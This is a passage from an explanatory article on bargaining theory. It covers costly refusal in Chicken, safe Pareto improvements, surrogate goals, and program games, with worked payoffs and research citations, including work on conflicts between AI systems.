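In other games, refusing after deterrence has failed can greatly reduce the refuser's own payoff. Suppose that a crash in Chicken gives each driver −100, a driver who dares against a swerver gets 5 and leaves the swerver with −1, and Player Two thinks 2 is a fair payoff for the other driver. If Player Two swerves about 97.1% of the time, the other driver expects slightly less than 2 from daring. But if the other driver dares anyway, they crash the remaining 2.9% of the time, and Player Two's expected payoff is about −3.9.

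### Making disagreement less costly

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how the players bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the concept formally so that players who delegate a game to representatives could benefit without predicting how the representatives would play it.

Surrogate goals are an earlier version of the idea. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed them in unpublished work in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named them a year later. Someone who expects threats adopts an extra goal that doesn't matter to them, and gives in to threats against it exactly as often as they would to threats against what they really value. If carrying out a threat against the extra goal is no worse for the other side, they can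 make that threat instead. Both sides bargain as before, but a threat does less harm if it is carried out.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) applies the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program has a default way to play and a rule for improving on bad results. Each works out what would happen if all the programs played their defaults. If every program's rule gives the same improvement on that result, they play it. Otherwise they play their defaults.

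In Miller's game, each program could insist by default on its own player's idea of fairness, which leads to (3, 0). If both rules replace (3, 0) with (4, 3/4), the players get Armstrong's result without first agreeing on which of them was right, though they still have to name the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions on the players' beliefs under which each would want to use a program of this kind, and the method they recommend leaves neither player worse off than giving in completely to the other would. That guarantee doesn't help against extreme demands in Miller's game, because a player who gives in completely gets the same payoff as from disagreeing, which is 3 for Player One and 0 for Player Two.

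Making disagreement less harmful can also encourage it. If Player Two refuses Player One's plan a third of the time, but each refusal now leads to (4, 3/4), Player One averages 4⅓ by insisting, so the refusals no longer deter Player One from insisting. The players could avoid rewarding Player One by replacing (3, 0) with (3, 3/2) instead. If Player Two still accepted two times in three, the players would average (4, 1), and the refusals would waste nothing. But Player Two would get more from refusing than accepting, and would want to refuse every time.

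So the players must bargain as if failure still led to (3, 0), and each must believe the other is doing so. Checking this may be difficult. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that others can verify only after the game, and show that in some settings it is computationally hard even to determine whether a safe Pareto improvement exists.

In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which concerns conflicts between AI systems, DiGiovanni (2026) warns that an agent could lock itself into a commitment that rules out safe Pareto improvements before it has considered them. In Miller's game, this would happen if Player One submitted a program that demanded 9/2 and had no rule for when Player Two's program asked for 1.
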